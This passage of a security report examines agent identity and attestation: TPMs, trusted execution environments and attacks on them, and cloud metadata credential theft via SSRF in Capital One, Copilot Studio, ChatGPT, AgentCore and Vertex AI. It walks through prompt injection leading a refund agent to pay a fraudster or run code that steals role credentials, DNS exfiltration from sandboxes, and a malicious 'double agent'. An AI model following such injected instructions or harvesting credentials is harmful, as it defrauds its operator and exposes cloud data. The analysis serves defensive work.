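If an attacker replaces the bootloader, the firmware measures the replacement before running it, so P1 differs from its expected value. The replacement can then send the TPM a false hash for the kernel, but it cannot make the register reach the expected P2 without breaking the hash function. When a verifier sends a nonce, the TPM signs it together with the register's value. The machine also sends a log of the individual hashes, so the verifier can recompute the chain and find the component that changed.

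Birkholz and colleagues point out that a TPM depends on other components to collect and supply measurements. If the first firmware to run supplied false hashes, the TPM would sign the result like any other. Engineers call this first component in the chain a root of trust, and the verifier has to accept it on the manufacturer's assurance.

Measured boot would reveal a kernel altered before startup, but by itself it would not detect an attacker who gains root on a machine that booted correctly, which is the case Unit 42 studied. The register keeps its approved value, and the TPM continues to sign it.

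### Trusted execution environments

The company needs hardware isolation to protect the refund agent from anyone with root access to the host. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Intel's older SGX technology creates enclaves, which hold part of a program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine and encrypt its memory. Intel plans to drop SGX in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, so a new agent deployment would probably use a protected virtual machine.

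The host loads the initial contents of the virtual machine, and trusted firmware hashes them into a launch measurement that the host should not be able to change. Once the refund agent is running, it generates a key pair and requests an attestation report that includes a hash of its public key and the verifier's nonce. The hardware signs these together with the launch measurement, using a key that the chip maker has certified. The verifier can then issue a certificate for that public key, knowing that the private key exists only in encrypted memory. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a design that uses this kind of report to check an AI system that reviews grant applications. The paper limits its conclusion to how the system was launched.

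| Evidence | What it identifies | What can make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel and Kubernetes records | The image, service account and machine of a running container | An attacker with root on the machine |
| TPM measured boot | Firmware, bootloader and kernel at startup | False hashes from the first firmware, or a break-in after startup |
| TEE report | The initial contents of a protected virtual machine or enclave | A flaw in the chip's protection, or a dishonest chip maker |

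With a TEE, users still have to trust the chip maker, but no longer the cloud provider's operating system and hypervisor. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, says a user has to assume that AMD's chips contain no back doors, the company guards its root keys, its security firmware has no exploitable flaws, and its key service issues genuine certificates.

The chip also has to get its signing key somehow. If the factory generates the key elsewhere and copies it onto the chip, it needs other keys to protect the copying, and Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is recursive. This moves secret zero to the factory, which is still an improvement because the manufacturer can deal with it once per chip in a guarded building, instead of the company dealing with it for every container. If the chip generates its own key, the factory only has to record the right public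 key.

The evidence also has to belong to the machine at the other end of the connection. Putting a public key in the report should ensure this, but binding the two has proved hard inside TLS. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines a TEE report with an encrypted connection. His team tested seven ways of binding the report to the connection, and none prevented a relay, in which a client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a compromised one. The flaw affected Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. An IETF working group is now building formal verification into its standards for attested connections.

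### Attacks on the hardware

A server's memory modules sit outside the processor, so TEEs encrypt what they store there. In 2025 and 2026, researchers broke this protection several times with interposers, small circuit boards that fit between the processor and a memory module. Battering RAM and WireTap, both from 2025, worked on the older DDR4 type of memory. TEE.fail followed in October 2025 and worked on the DDR5 memory in current servers. According to SecurityWeek, it could extract cryptographic keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including attestation keys. Someone with a stolen attestation key can sign a report that approved software is running even if it is not running anywhere.

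*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the way these processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and changing that requires new hardware.

The latest physical attack, described in *DDRop* by De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), exploits a different weakness. The processor can tell that memory is encrypted but not whether it is current, so it accepts old contents as new. The attacker must already control the server's software and needs brief physical access once to install a device made from about $159 worth of parts. On Intel TDX, the researchers made their own virtual machine pass attestation as if it were running someone else's trusted software. Intel's optional stronger protection mode does not prevent this forgery. The attack also interferes with protected virtual machines on AMD's chips. The Hacker News'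 *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that earlier attacks on DDR5 could only read data, while this one changes the data the processor receives.

AMD and Intel both regard physical attacks as outside what their products promise to stop. AMD said in its notice on TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), that it did not plan to provide mitigations. Intel (2025) said that TEE.fail did not change its earlier position on WireTap and Battering RAM. De Meulemeester's team told both companies about DDRop before publishing it.

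How much this matters depends on who has physical access to the server. *TEE Anchor* argues that machines in a cloud provider's guarded data centres are harder to attack, and a company that mainly fears break-ins over the network can probably accept the risk. De Meulemeester and colleagues object that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider. They list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways to gain access to the hardware.

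There is more reason to worry when an agent belongs to another company. Suppose a supplier's purchasing agent sends example.org a TEE report to show that it runs approved code. The supplier has the most reason to cheat and also the easiest access, since it owns the server and can open it at any time. Guards at example.org's own data centre would not help. The verifier would have to accept only particular chips in places it has reason to trust, instead of any genuine chip. Birkholz and colleagues described this option in 2023, with owners vouching for their own devices, and *TEE Anchor* proposes a similar endorsement by organizations that works across different kinds of TEE.

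Some recent attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software alone to extract the secret seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. In September, *Mior* (2026) showed that a malicious hypervisor could read and change a protected virtual machine's memory on SEV-SNP, or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* leaked data from protected virtual machines to privileged software on the host. AMD assigned SKYFALL a vulnerability number, which suggests that it accepts responsibility for software attacks, unlike those that use interposers. For a company choosing a TEE today, software attacks are arguably more troubling than physical ones, because SEV-SNP is meant to keep a hostile hypervisor out.

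### Identical evidence, different behaviour

Suppose the hardware works perfectly, and two copies of the refund agent start at 10:00 from the same image, each in its own TEE. One receives Alice's request. The other reads an order whose notes contain text a fraudster wrote to make the model send money elsewhere. The verifier approves both copies because they produce the same launch measurement. *AMD SEV-SNP* states, "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." Attestation guarantees even less about an agent's behavior, because correct code will do different things depending on the text the model reads.

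Measuring more things helps only if the verifier has an expected hash to compare each one with. Before it deploys the agent, the company can approve an image, a system prompt (the standing instructions that it gives the model) and a list of tools, and record their hashes as reference values, but it can't do this for an email that a customer writes later. The agent could log a hash of each conversation, which would help to establish afterwards what it had read, but the verifier would have nothing to compare that hash with at 10:00.

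The evidence often omits the model too. If the refund agent calls a model over the internet, its image contains only the code that makes the call. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) warns that an agent can present a correctly issued SVID while running a compromised model. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) notes that customers who reach a model through a cloud service usually cannot have it run in a TEE. It suggests instead running the declared model again on the recorded inputs and comparing the outputs, or having the provider supply a cryptographic proof of the whole computation. Neither would reveal a fraudulent instruction among the inputs, because the right model would have followed it faithfully. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* also notes that an agent in a TEE can acquire new tools without changing its attested identity.

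### Proposals that measure more

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) covers several of the items that a company can approve in advance. Just before each call to the model, a monitor compares the model, the code of certain tools and a hash of the system prompt with the values recorded when the company set up the agent. If anything differs, the monitor blocks the run. This check would catch an altered system prompt, which an ordinary image measurement misses when the prompt is stored outside the image.

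So far this is a simulation. The checks run in the same process as the rest of the system, produce no signed report and do not cover the container or the host. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* argues that a signature would add nothing, since no separate, untrusted party does the measuring. That holds in the simulation, but in a real deployment the payment service would need evidence from something that a compromised agent process could not alter. The monitor also does not check agents that the request reaches later.

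Other proposals extend the hardware evidence. *Who Governs the Machine?* describes the Trusted Agent Platform, which puts several agents in one protected virtual machine and combines their measurements into a single attested identity. The survey *AI Identity* (2026) describes CrossGuard, which ties each agent's identity to its TEE and lets Intel and AMD machines verify each other. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) attests the guardrail, the software that filters what an agent takes in or does. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) combines RFC 9334 with records of an agent's actions. Its tests used a TPM emulated in software, so they can show that the formats fit together but not that the records would survive an attack on a real machine.

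*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) describes a design that gives an agent an SVID for its identity and a separate short-lived token for one class of action. The token is tied to the enclave's measurement so that a compromised process on the host cannot reuse it. According to Sharma, remote attestation takes 200 milliseconds or more per round trip. To avoid this delay on every action, the design attests once per period, for example every 60 seconds, and relies on the cached result in between.

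EHV also limits what the model can write by blocking any output that does not fit a rule set of permitted actions. For the refund agent, the rules could allow only a refund of up to $50 on order 1042. Sharma tested a simplified model of the design with a program that explores its possible states. The program found 324 distinct states, none with a forbidden action. This is useful evidence about the logic, but Sharma has yet to test the design on real TEE hardware, and the simplified model does not cover whether that hardware would withstand DDRop or Mior.

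Sharma acknowledges that a harmful action will still go through if it fits the rules, and that the audit log will record it as compliant. For example, if a fraudster persuades the refund agent that order 1042 arrived broken, the $50 refund is within the rules.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting an agent's actions instead of its image. Its system, AEGIS, checks whether the observed actions of agents on supercomputers fit constraints derived from their authorized jobs. It also looks for patterns across agents that share a cluster. This is closer to what the payment service needs than any image hash. If the refund agent suddenly read 500 orders, its image would be unchanged, but its actions would no longer fit Alice's request. The company would then have to trust the action monitor and whoever turned "refund at most $50 on order 1042" into constraints.

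## How do cloud metadata services issue credentials, and how have forged requests reached them?

Cloud providers also give programs credentials without a bootstrap secret. Each virtual machine can reach a metadata service, a local address where software can fetch temporary credentials and facts about the machine. SPIRE's node agents use this service on Amazon's cloud to get the machine's signed identity document. Ordinary applications mostly use it to get credentials.

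On AWS, the metadata service is at 169.254.169.254, a link-local address. Routers don't forward traffic for such addresses, so only software on the machine should be able to reach the service. An administrator attaches a role (a named set of permissions) to the machine, and the service supplies the role's credentials, which Amazon replaces frequently. According to AWS's 2019 post *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*, this meant customers no longer had to write keys into their programs or distribute them to machines by hand.

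An agent's execution role is the set of cloud permissions attached to the environment it runs in. Suppose the refund agent's machine has a role that can read the company's photographs of damaged goods in cloud storage. The agent can fetch credentials when it starts and look at the photograph for order 1042 without anyone storing a key on the machine.

The design assumes that any request from the machine comes from software entitled to the credentials. Unlike SPIRE's node agent, the metadata service can't identify which process is calling. IMDSv1, the original version of Amazon's service, answered requests without checking the caller. The refund agent, a log collector and a forgotten test web server on the same machine would all get the same role. The credentials are also bearer credentials. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) points out that cloud providers expose their control interfaces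 to the internet, so an attacker can use stolen credentials from anywhere unless the customer has restricted them.

### Server-side request forgery

Many programs fetch web addresses that somebody else supplies. The refund agent, for example, might have a tool that downloads a photograph from a link in a customer's complaint. The tool runs inside the company's network, so it can reach addresses that the customer can't. If the link points to one of those addresses and the tool doesn't block it, the company's server makes the request for the customer. Tricking a server into sending a request to an address the attacker chose is called server-side request forgery (SSRF).

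If the chosen address is the metadata service, the request comes from the machine itself, and the reply may contain the role's credentials. A tool that shows its user whatever it fetched would then reveal them to the attacker, who needs no password and no code running on the server. The link-local address doesn't prevent this, because it only keeps out traffic from other machines. The photograph tool has legitimate authority, based on little more than its location, and the attacker gets the tool to use that authority for someone who lacks it. A program misused in this way is called a confused deputy.

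Such flaws turn up in well-known organizations. Datadog Security Labs' *From detection to enforcement* found many metadata-related reports on HackerOne, a site where researchers report vulnerabilities. Two critical ones concerned the US Department of Defense, and a third concerned the search engine DuckDuckGo.

### The Capital One breach

The best-documented case is the 2019 theft of credit card applications from Capital One, an American bank that rented servers from AWS. According to the first official account, FBI investigator Joel Martini's *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019), a misconfigured firewall let outside commands reach one of the bank's servers. The intruder obtained credentials for a role whose name suggests it belonged to the firewall, used them to list more than 700 storage folders, and copied data from the folders the role could read. Capital One's logs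 show copying on 22 March. The bank learned of the leak on 17 July, when a stranger emailed to say some of its data seemed to be on GitHub.

The complaint does not name the technique, but Krebs on Security (2019) identified it as SSRF against the metadata service and reported that the firewall had permission to list and read the files in any of the bank's storage folders. Stephen Schmidt, then AWS's chief information security officer, told Senator Ron Wyden that the intruder had used SSRF but that it was not the "primary factor", according to CIO Dive. Schmidt had a point about the permissions, since a firewall has no obvious reason to read credit card applications, and with a narrower role the stolen credentials might have been of little use. But the intruder could use those permissions only because the metadata service gave the credentials to an outsider.

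Capital One estimated that the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. Most of the data came from card applications, which included names, addresses, dates of birth and credit histories. According to Martini's complaint, the data also included roughly 120,000 Social Security numbers and 77,000 bank account numbers.

Paige Thompson, the former Amazon engineer who broke into Capital One's systems, had scanned millions of AWS addresses for vulnerable systems. The Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Thompson* (2025) says that Thompson obtained credentials from at least 200 organizations and stole data from at least 30. Schmidt had told Wyden that AWS knew of no noteworthy customer compromises besides Capital One's, though it might not have heard of a few small ones. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) lists a state agency, a foreign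 telecommunications group and a public university among the other victims.

Before trial, Thompson's lawyers argued that the servers had "automatically" authorized access by returning the credentials. In its *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Counts 2 Through 8* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington refused to dismiss the charges on that ground. It held that only a computer's owner, or a similar authority, can authorize access, and that the technical ability to get in is not authorization. IMDSv1 could not make that distinction because it returned credentials to anyone able to send the request. In June 2022, a jury convicted Thompson of wire fraud and six counts of computer fraud and abuse. The trial judge sentenced Thompson to time served, about 100 days, and five years' probation, but the Ninth Circuit vacated that sentence in March 2025 and ordered a new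 one.

The OCC (2020), the US regulator of national banks, fined Capital One $80 million in August 2020. According to the OCC's *Consent Order* (2020), the bank had failed to assess the risks properly before moving its systems to the cloud in about 2015. The regulator also criticized the bank's network controls, its handling of alerts and an internal audit that missed numerous weaknesses. Capital One neither admitted nor denied these findings. The order does not mention the metadata service, so it does not address how much of the blame belonged to Amazon.

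Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether Amazon's failure to protect customers against SSRF was an unfair business practice, according to *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, published by Wyden's office. CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services* quotes them comparing Amazon with Google, which had included mandatory protections since 2013, and Microsoft, which had done so since 2017.

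### The four protections in IMDSv2

Amazon released a second version of the service, IMDSv2, in late 2019. It requires a program to open a session and obtain a secret token, then include that token in every later request. Amazon's announcement describes four protections and the kind of mistake each one addresses.

The program must open the session with a PUT request, a type that browsers and websites rarely use. This requirement protects against misconfigured web application firewalls like the one exploited at Capital One. These firewalls often pass on requests unchanged, so the metadata service can't detect from a request's contents that it came from outside. But Amazon examined other companies' firewalls and their common misconfigurations, and found that the vast majority did not let PUT requests through.

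The second protection concerns reverse proxies, servers that forward outside requests to internal systems. A proxy normally adds a header, a labelled line in the request, giving the original caller's address. IMDSv2 does not issue a token if that header is present, so an outsider usually cannot open a session through a badly configured proxy.

The secret token mainly protects against SSRF in ordinary applications. An attacker who controls only the address that a program fetches cannot change the request type to get a token, or attach a token to a later request. The token lasts for at most six hours and works only on the machine where the session began. The program fetches it when needed, so it is not a bootstrap secret that someone must deliver beforehand.

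The last protection is for machines accidentally set up to forward network traffic, for example as a router or VPN. Every packet carries a counter, and each device that forwards the packet subtracts one and discards it if the counter reaches zero. The counter typically starts at 64, but for the reply containing the token it starts at 1 by default, so the reply reaches software on the machine but the machine will discard it instead of forwarding it.

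This limit can also stop containers from reaching the service, since their traffic may cross a small virtual network inside the machine. Datadog Security Labs' *Misconfiguration Spotlight* (2023) notes that Amazon Linux 2023, a standard system image, raises the limit to 2 so containers can get through. The higher limit is convenient if the refund agent needs the machine's role, but it only adds risk if the agent gets everything it needs through its SVID.

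Amazon's announcement called IMDSv1 "fully secure", which is hard to reconcile with a list of four ways outsiders might reach it. Amazon presumably meant that the service worked as designed and that the mistakes were in customers' software, but this distinction didn't help customers whose credentials were stolen.

IMDSv2 still does not identify the calling program. It checks for signs that a request came from outside, so a malicious program already on the machine can open a session like any other program. Datadog's 2026 study describes malware in hijacked software packages that looks for metadata credentials from inside the machine. An agent that executes code on a machine with a metadata service has similar access.

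### Defaults and adoption

When Amazon introduced IMDSv2, it left both IMDSv1 and IMDSv2 on by default. A machine that accepts both gets little benefit from IMDSv2, because an attacker can keep using IMDSv1. Customers could require IMDSv2 or disable the metadata service altogether. They could also write access rules that reject credentials obtained through IMDSv1, since Amazon marks each set of credentials with the version that delivered it.

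The default now depends on how the customer creates the machine. In November 2023 Amazon said that new instance types (models of virtual machine) would use only IMDSv2 from mid-2024, though customers could re-enable the old version during the transition. InfoQ reported this along with plans for an account-wide default setting in February 2024. Amazon Linux 2023 and the quick-start option in Amazon's web console already required the new version. Not all older instance types and images did. Companies shouldn't assume that a new machine is protected, since *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) reports that newly created machines often still allow both versions.

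Datadog, a monitoring and security company, measures IMDSv2 adoption among its own customers. In September 2022, as many as 93% of their AWS machines did not enforce IMDSv2. Enforcement rose to 21% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and about half in 2025, with older machines lagging behind. Around half of the machines therefore still accepted metadata requests without a token six years after IMDSv2 was released. The November 2026 edition of Datadog's study does not update the figure. Datadog's customers may not be typical, and some machines that permit IMDSv1 may never use it.

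The problem has since become more pressing. Datadog found that the median number of serious known vulnerabilities in a cloud workload rose from 4 in February 2026 to 16 in November, as AI models made flaws easier to find. The count covers every kind of flaw, so it doesn't measure SSRF directly. But Datadog also reports that autonomous agents can now combine ordinary weaknesses, such as exposed metadata and overly broad credentials, into intrusions lasting several days.

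### A fixed header or a session

Microsoft Azure's metadata service uses a simpler check. It requires a fixed header in each request and refuses requests that carry the header added by proxies. The required header is the same for everyone and is not secret, but the check works because an attacker who can only choose the request's address usually cannot also add a header.

AWS considered a fixed header and rejected it. Its engineers studied real vulnerabilities and found many that let the attacker set arbitrary headers, because the flaw was in how the application handled headers. A fixed header offers no protection against these attacks. With a session, the attacker must also send the unusual request type, read the token in the reply and include it in a second request. AWS calls this combination "always strictly more effective" than a fixed header.

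Requiring a session seems stronger than requiring a fixed header, because anyone who can do everything a session requires could also add the header, while the reverse is not true. But an earlier edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* notes that Azure and Google Cloud enforced their protections by default, whereas AWS customers historically had to require IMDSv2 on each machine. In 2022, a weaker check that applied to every machine probably gave more protection than a stronger one that over 90% of machines did not enforce.

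### Copilot Studio

A 2024 vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot Studio shows why Amazon was worried about headers. Customers use the product to build chat assistants, which can send a web request when a user types a certain phrase. Tenable's *SSRFing the Web with the Help of Copilot Studio* describes how the security company's researchers directed such a request to the metadata service of the machine running the product.

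Microsoft had tried to prevent this by filtering addresses, but the researchers got around the filter. The mandatory header did not stop them either, because Copilot Studio let builders set their own headers. Azure also refuses proxied requests, but this did not block the attack. The researchers obtained access tokens for the machine's identity and used them to get read and write keys to an internal Microsoft database.

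That database accepted connections only from Microsoft's own infrastructure, which included Copilot Studio. The database and the metadata service both treated a request's origin as evidence that it was legitimate, and the researchers could send requests from Copilot Studio. They could also reach other machines on the local network.

Tenable tested the flaw from several customer accounts. It did not find other customers' data immediately accessible, but it confirmed that customers shared the affected infrastructure, so damage there could have spread to other customers. Microsoft responded quickly, rated the flaw critical and assigned it CVE-2024-38206.

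### ChatGPT's custom GPTs

A similar flaw in ChatGPT became public in November 2025. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up for a particular purpose. Its Actions feature can call outside services at web addresses the user provides. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure* reports that OpenAI did not properly validate these addresses. Jacob Krut, an engineer at Open Security, discovered the flaw while building a custom GPT and used it to reach the Azure metadata service behind ChatGPT.

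Krut obtained an access token for the identity under which ChatGPT ran on Azure. According to SecurityWeek, the token could have led to access to OpenAI's cloud infrastructure, but the article does not say which permissions it carried. The possible damage is therefore harder to judge than in the Copilot Studio case, where Tenable traced the access to a particular database. Krut reported the flaw through OpenAI's bug bounty program and said the company rated it high severity and quickly fixed it.

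### Why agents that fetch addresses are exposed

In many older applications, SSRF lets an attacker change a destination that the developer meant to control. Custom GPTs and Copilot Studio let users choose the destination because the feature is meant to connect to outside services. The developer therefore has to permit almost every address on the internet while blocking a few internal ones. These tools may also let users set headers or choose the request type, since real services require both. This gives users much of the control that attackers must lack for metadata services' protections to work.

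LibreChat, an open-source program resembling ChatGPT, did not by default restrict which services its agents could call, so they could reach internal components that came with the standard installation. NVD's *CVE-2025-69222 Detail*, a January 2026 entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes this flaw. The developers have since fixed it.

With an agent, the address may not come from the user. The model might find it in a web page or an email, or get it wrong. Prompt injection, text in an agent's input that makes the model follow someone else's instructions, could therefore lead an agent to request an internal address even though Alice, the agent's user, has done nothing suspicious. The metadata service would receive the same request wherever the address came from.

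Filtering addresses is worthwhile, but the Copilot Studio case suggests that a company shouldn't depend on it. Tenable had recently found a way past similar restrictions in two other Microsoft products, Azure AI Studio and Azure ML Studio. It is safer to limit what the fetching tool can reach. The company could run the refund agent's photograph tool in a separate environment with no execution role and no route to internal services. A forged request that got past the filter would then have no credentials to collect. However, the company would have to maintain another service, and the tool could no longer read the company's storage directly.

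When a program does need a role, the role's permissions determine how much damage a thief can do with its credentials. Tafani-Dereeper recommends comparing the permissions a role has with those it uses, and tools from Amazon and Google can do this automatically. Capital One told the FBI that the stolen role did not normally list storage folders, so this comparison might have flagged that permission before anyone misused it.

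Companies can also restrict where credentials work, for example by accepting them only from their own network. Datadog calls such a restriction a data perimeter, and found that 55% of the organizations it studied had at least one on AWS in 2026, up from 40% a year earlier. Perimeters and tokens bound to a private key can both stop a thief who copies credentials to a laptop. A perimeter would not have protected Microsoft's database, because Tenable's requests came from inside the permitted network.

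## What changes when the agent can run code next to the metadata service?

IMDSv2's session token hinders outsiders who can only forge a request. Programs running on the machine can get a token by design, because ordinary software needs one to fetch its role's credentials. An attacker who can get an agent to run code can therefore request a token the same way.

Suppose the company lets the refund agent write and run short programs, for example to brighten a dark photograph of the damaged goods in order 1042. The programs run in a separate virtual machine at Amazon, and the machine's execution role can read the company's photograph folder. A hidden instruction in a customer's complaint leads the model to write a program that brightens the photograph and also collects the role's credentials from the metadata service. The program's request for those credentials is correctly formed and comes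 from the machine itself, as normal requests do.

### The same missing check in two places

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, generally available since October 2025, is a set of services for building and hosting agents. Its runtime hosts an agent that the customer has written. Its managed harness supplies a ready-made agent, and the customer chooses the model and tools. AgentCore also has a code interpreter, which runs programs that agents write, and a browser that agents can control. All four normally run in microVMs, small virtual machines that each serve one session. Each microVM has a metadata service much like the one on an ordinary AWS machine.

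In 2025, Unit 42 found that this service answered requests without a session token, as IMDSv1 did. This was a serious weakness in the runtime, which isn't meant to execute outsiders' code, because a token requirement would have obstructed anyone exploiting an SSRF flaw in the agent. Unit 42 did not consider the missing check a vulnerability in the code interpreter, which exists to run arbitrary code. A program there could get the credentials with or without the token requirement, though its absence made this slightly easier.

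Unit 42 reported the problem on 17 November 2025. Since 14 February 2026, the metadata service for newly deployed agents has accepted only requests with a token. Owners of older agents can turn on the same requirement with a setting that AWS's *RuntimeMetadataConfiguration* describes. For customers already using AgentCore, the February change left the code interpreter and browser able to make requests with or without a token by default. By Unit 42's reasoning, that hardly matters for the interpreter. It probably matters more for the browser, which visits addresses that someone else chose.

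### What the network mode protects

AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that "any code or actor running inside the VM can access these credentials", whichever network mode the customer selects.

The code interpreter has three such modes. Public mode allows internet access, VPC mode connects the interpreter to the customer's private network, and AWS originally described sandbox mode as complete isolation. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* reports that code in a sandboxed interpreter could still obtain the role's credentials. The interpreter returns output to whoever submitted the code, so a dishonest user could receive the credentials in the normal reply and then use them from another computer, even for AWS services that the sandbox couldn't reach.

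Isolation should be more useful against the hidden instruction in the complaint, because the program's output goes back to the refund agent and the fraudster needs another way to get the credentials out. But Unit 42 found that sandboxed programs could still look up internet domain names, and that these lookups could carry data out and instructions in. AWS then revised its guide to say that sandbox mode allows lookups and access to AWS's storage service. For customers who need complete isolation, AWS recommends VPC mode with a firewall to control the lookups.

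Unit 42 also points out that customers who trust the sandbox often give it powerful roles they would never attach to an interpreter with internet access. In those cases, calling it a sandbox may have done more harm than the gap in its network isolation.

### Who can use the role

People can get code into the virtual machine directly, as well as by manipulating an agent. Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* explains that anyone the company allows to run code in an interpreter can effectively use the interpreter's role.

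BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* extends this finding to all four services. For the runtime and the harness, a single permission lets a user run commands as root inside the microVM. The commands run beside the agent and don't pass through the model, so its safety filters don't apply. Amazon's ready-made full-access policy for AgentCore includes this permission, so some companies may have granted it without considering what it does. Agents that authenticate their callers with JWTs instead of AWS permissions reject such commands.

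A user can also create a new AgentCore resource with a more powerful role. This requires several permissions, including one to assign that role. BeyondTrust thinks companies often grant that permission too broadly, and advises them to check who can assign each role that AgentCore can use.

AWS recommends giving an execution role no more privileges than the people who can invoke the resource have, so nobody gains anything by taking the credentials. This rule suits a code interpreter but is awkward for some agents. A refund agent is useful partly because Alice can get a $50 refund made without having access to the payment system herself. Under the rule, she would need that access to use the agent.

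In its first article, Sonrai complained that customers couldn't attach access rules directly to AgentCore resources. AWS now describes such rules for the runtime in *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*. In November 2026 it added resource control policies, which let an organization limit access to AgentCore resources across all its accounts, according to *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. These rules control who may start a program, but not what the program does with the role afterwards.

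### What the logs record

By default, AWS's audit log records the creation of AgentCore resources but not their use. A company has to turn on a further category of events to see who ran something, when and from where. Even then the audit log omits the submitted command or code. BeyondTrust found that other logs sometimes hold it, depending on the service:

| AgentCore service | Can the customer create it without a role? | Record of submitted commands or code |
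|---|---|---|
| Runtime | No | Direct commands, in a log that AWS creates automatically |
| Managed harness | No | Direct commands, in a log that AWS creates automatically |
| Code interpreter | Yes | Submitted code, but only after the customer sets up log delivery |
| Browser | Yes | None; only general information about the session |

After a theft, the logs are harder to interpret because they don't show who used the credentials. Sonrai notes that AWS attributes anything done with the stolen credentials to the interpreter's role. If the refund agent's interpreter reads 300 photographs a day and a thief reads another 40, the extra reads may not stand out, and the log will attribute all 340 to the interpreter's role.

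### Amazon's answer

When Sonrai reported its findings, AWS replied that access to the metadata service was expected behaviour. Its shared responsibility model, which divides security duties between Amazon and its customers, requires customers to configure execution roles properly and avoid giving sessions excessive privileges. AWS did publish its credentials management page in response to the report.

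AWS is right about the design, since a program can't use a role directly without getting its credentials. But some customers got excessive privileges from Amazon's own tools. In a second study, Unit 42 examined the AgentCore starter toolkit, which creates an execution role when a developer deploys an agent. The role's permissions covered the whole AWS account instead of just that agent. They allowed the agent to download any container image in the account, run code in any code interpreter and invoke other agents. The agent could also read or alter other agents' memories if it knew their identifiers, and Unit 42 found one such identifier in a downloaded image.

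AWS told Unit 42 that these roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. That is good advice, but a developer who uses the quick setup gets a working agent and has little reason to read the warning. A narrower default role would have protected developers who never read it.

### Vertex AI

Unit 42's *Double Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem with default permissions at Google. The researchers built an agent with Google's development kit, gave it a tool that exposed the credentials available to the agent, and deployed it on Vertex AI Agent Engine, Google's hosting service for agents. When someone called the agent, the tool queried the metadata service and returned an access token.

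The token belonged to an account that Google creates and manages for each project. Google calls this a "service agent", although it isn't an AI agent. The account could list and read every storage bucket in the customer's project. If the company had deployed the refund agent this way, the agent could have read any payroll files stored in the same project as the photographs of broken goods.

The researchers also used the token to download Vertex AI container images that ordinary customer accounts couldn't open, and to read deployment files in the Google-managed project that hosted their agent. Those files mentioned another restricted bucket, but the token didn't give access to it. Google told Unit 42 that separate controls prevented the account from changing the production images, so a thief could not have used the token to tamper with other customers' agents through those images.

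The token also couldn't open anyone's mail. Its scopes, which determine the Google services it can be used with, included Gmail, Calendar and Drive, but by default the account had no permissions for a customer's data in those services. Customers couldn't remove the unnecessary scopes, however, so an administrator who later granted the account more permissions would have had one less safeguard.

Unit 42 deployed the hostile agent itself, so the test shows what a malicious or compromised agent could do once it was running, but not how an outsider would get in. Unit 42 suggests that attackers might disguise such agents as useful ones and share them online for developers to deploy.

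In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) of the security company XM Cyber had already described how an insider with permission to update an existing agent could add code to one of its tools and obtain the same default account's credentials. These gave access to stored conversations, the agent's memories, and the project's storage. The insider didn't need any of those permissions beforehand.

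Their second finding concerned Ray on Vertex AI, a service for spreading computing work over many machines. A user with the read-only Viewer role could open a root shell on a cluster's main machine from Google's web console. With the credentials there, the user could read and write data in storage and in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, but the credentials' limited scope blocked attempts to use the account's powers over other accounts.

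Google told XM Cyber that both services were "working as intended" and passed the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed. That answer is reasonable for updating an agent, since anyone who can change a program's code can usually do whatever the program can. The problem in that case was how much the default account could do. It is much harder to justify giving a root shell to someone with a role called Viewer.

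After Unit 42's report, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses, and changed the development kit's deployment process. It advised customers to replace the default account with one of their own that has only the permissions the agent needs. Like Amazon's response, this leaves most of the work to the customer.

### No role, or a narrower one

Model-written code is safest when it runs without an execution role. BeyondTrust recommends creating code interpreters and browsers without a role unless they need to call AWS directly, because then there are no role credentials to steal. The refund agent could fetch the photograph itself, pass it to the interpreter and receive the brightened copy. A hostile program could still damage or leak that photograph, but it couldn't reach the rest of the folder.

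The drawback is that the agent has to move every file in and out, which is easy for one photograph but impractical for an interpreter that analyses terabytes of sales data. The agent still needs permission to read photographs. If it runs in AgentCore's runtime or harness, it must have a role, so the company has to keep model-written code out of that microVM as well. SPIRE wouldn't remove this problem. If the refund agent ran the code in its own Kubernetes container, the program would match the same selectors as the agent and could obtain the agent's SVID.

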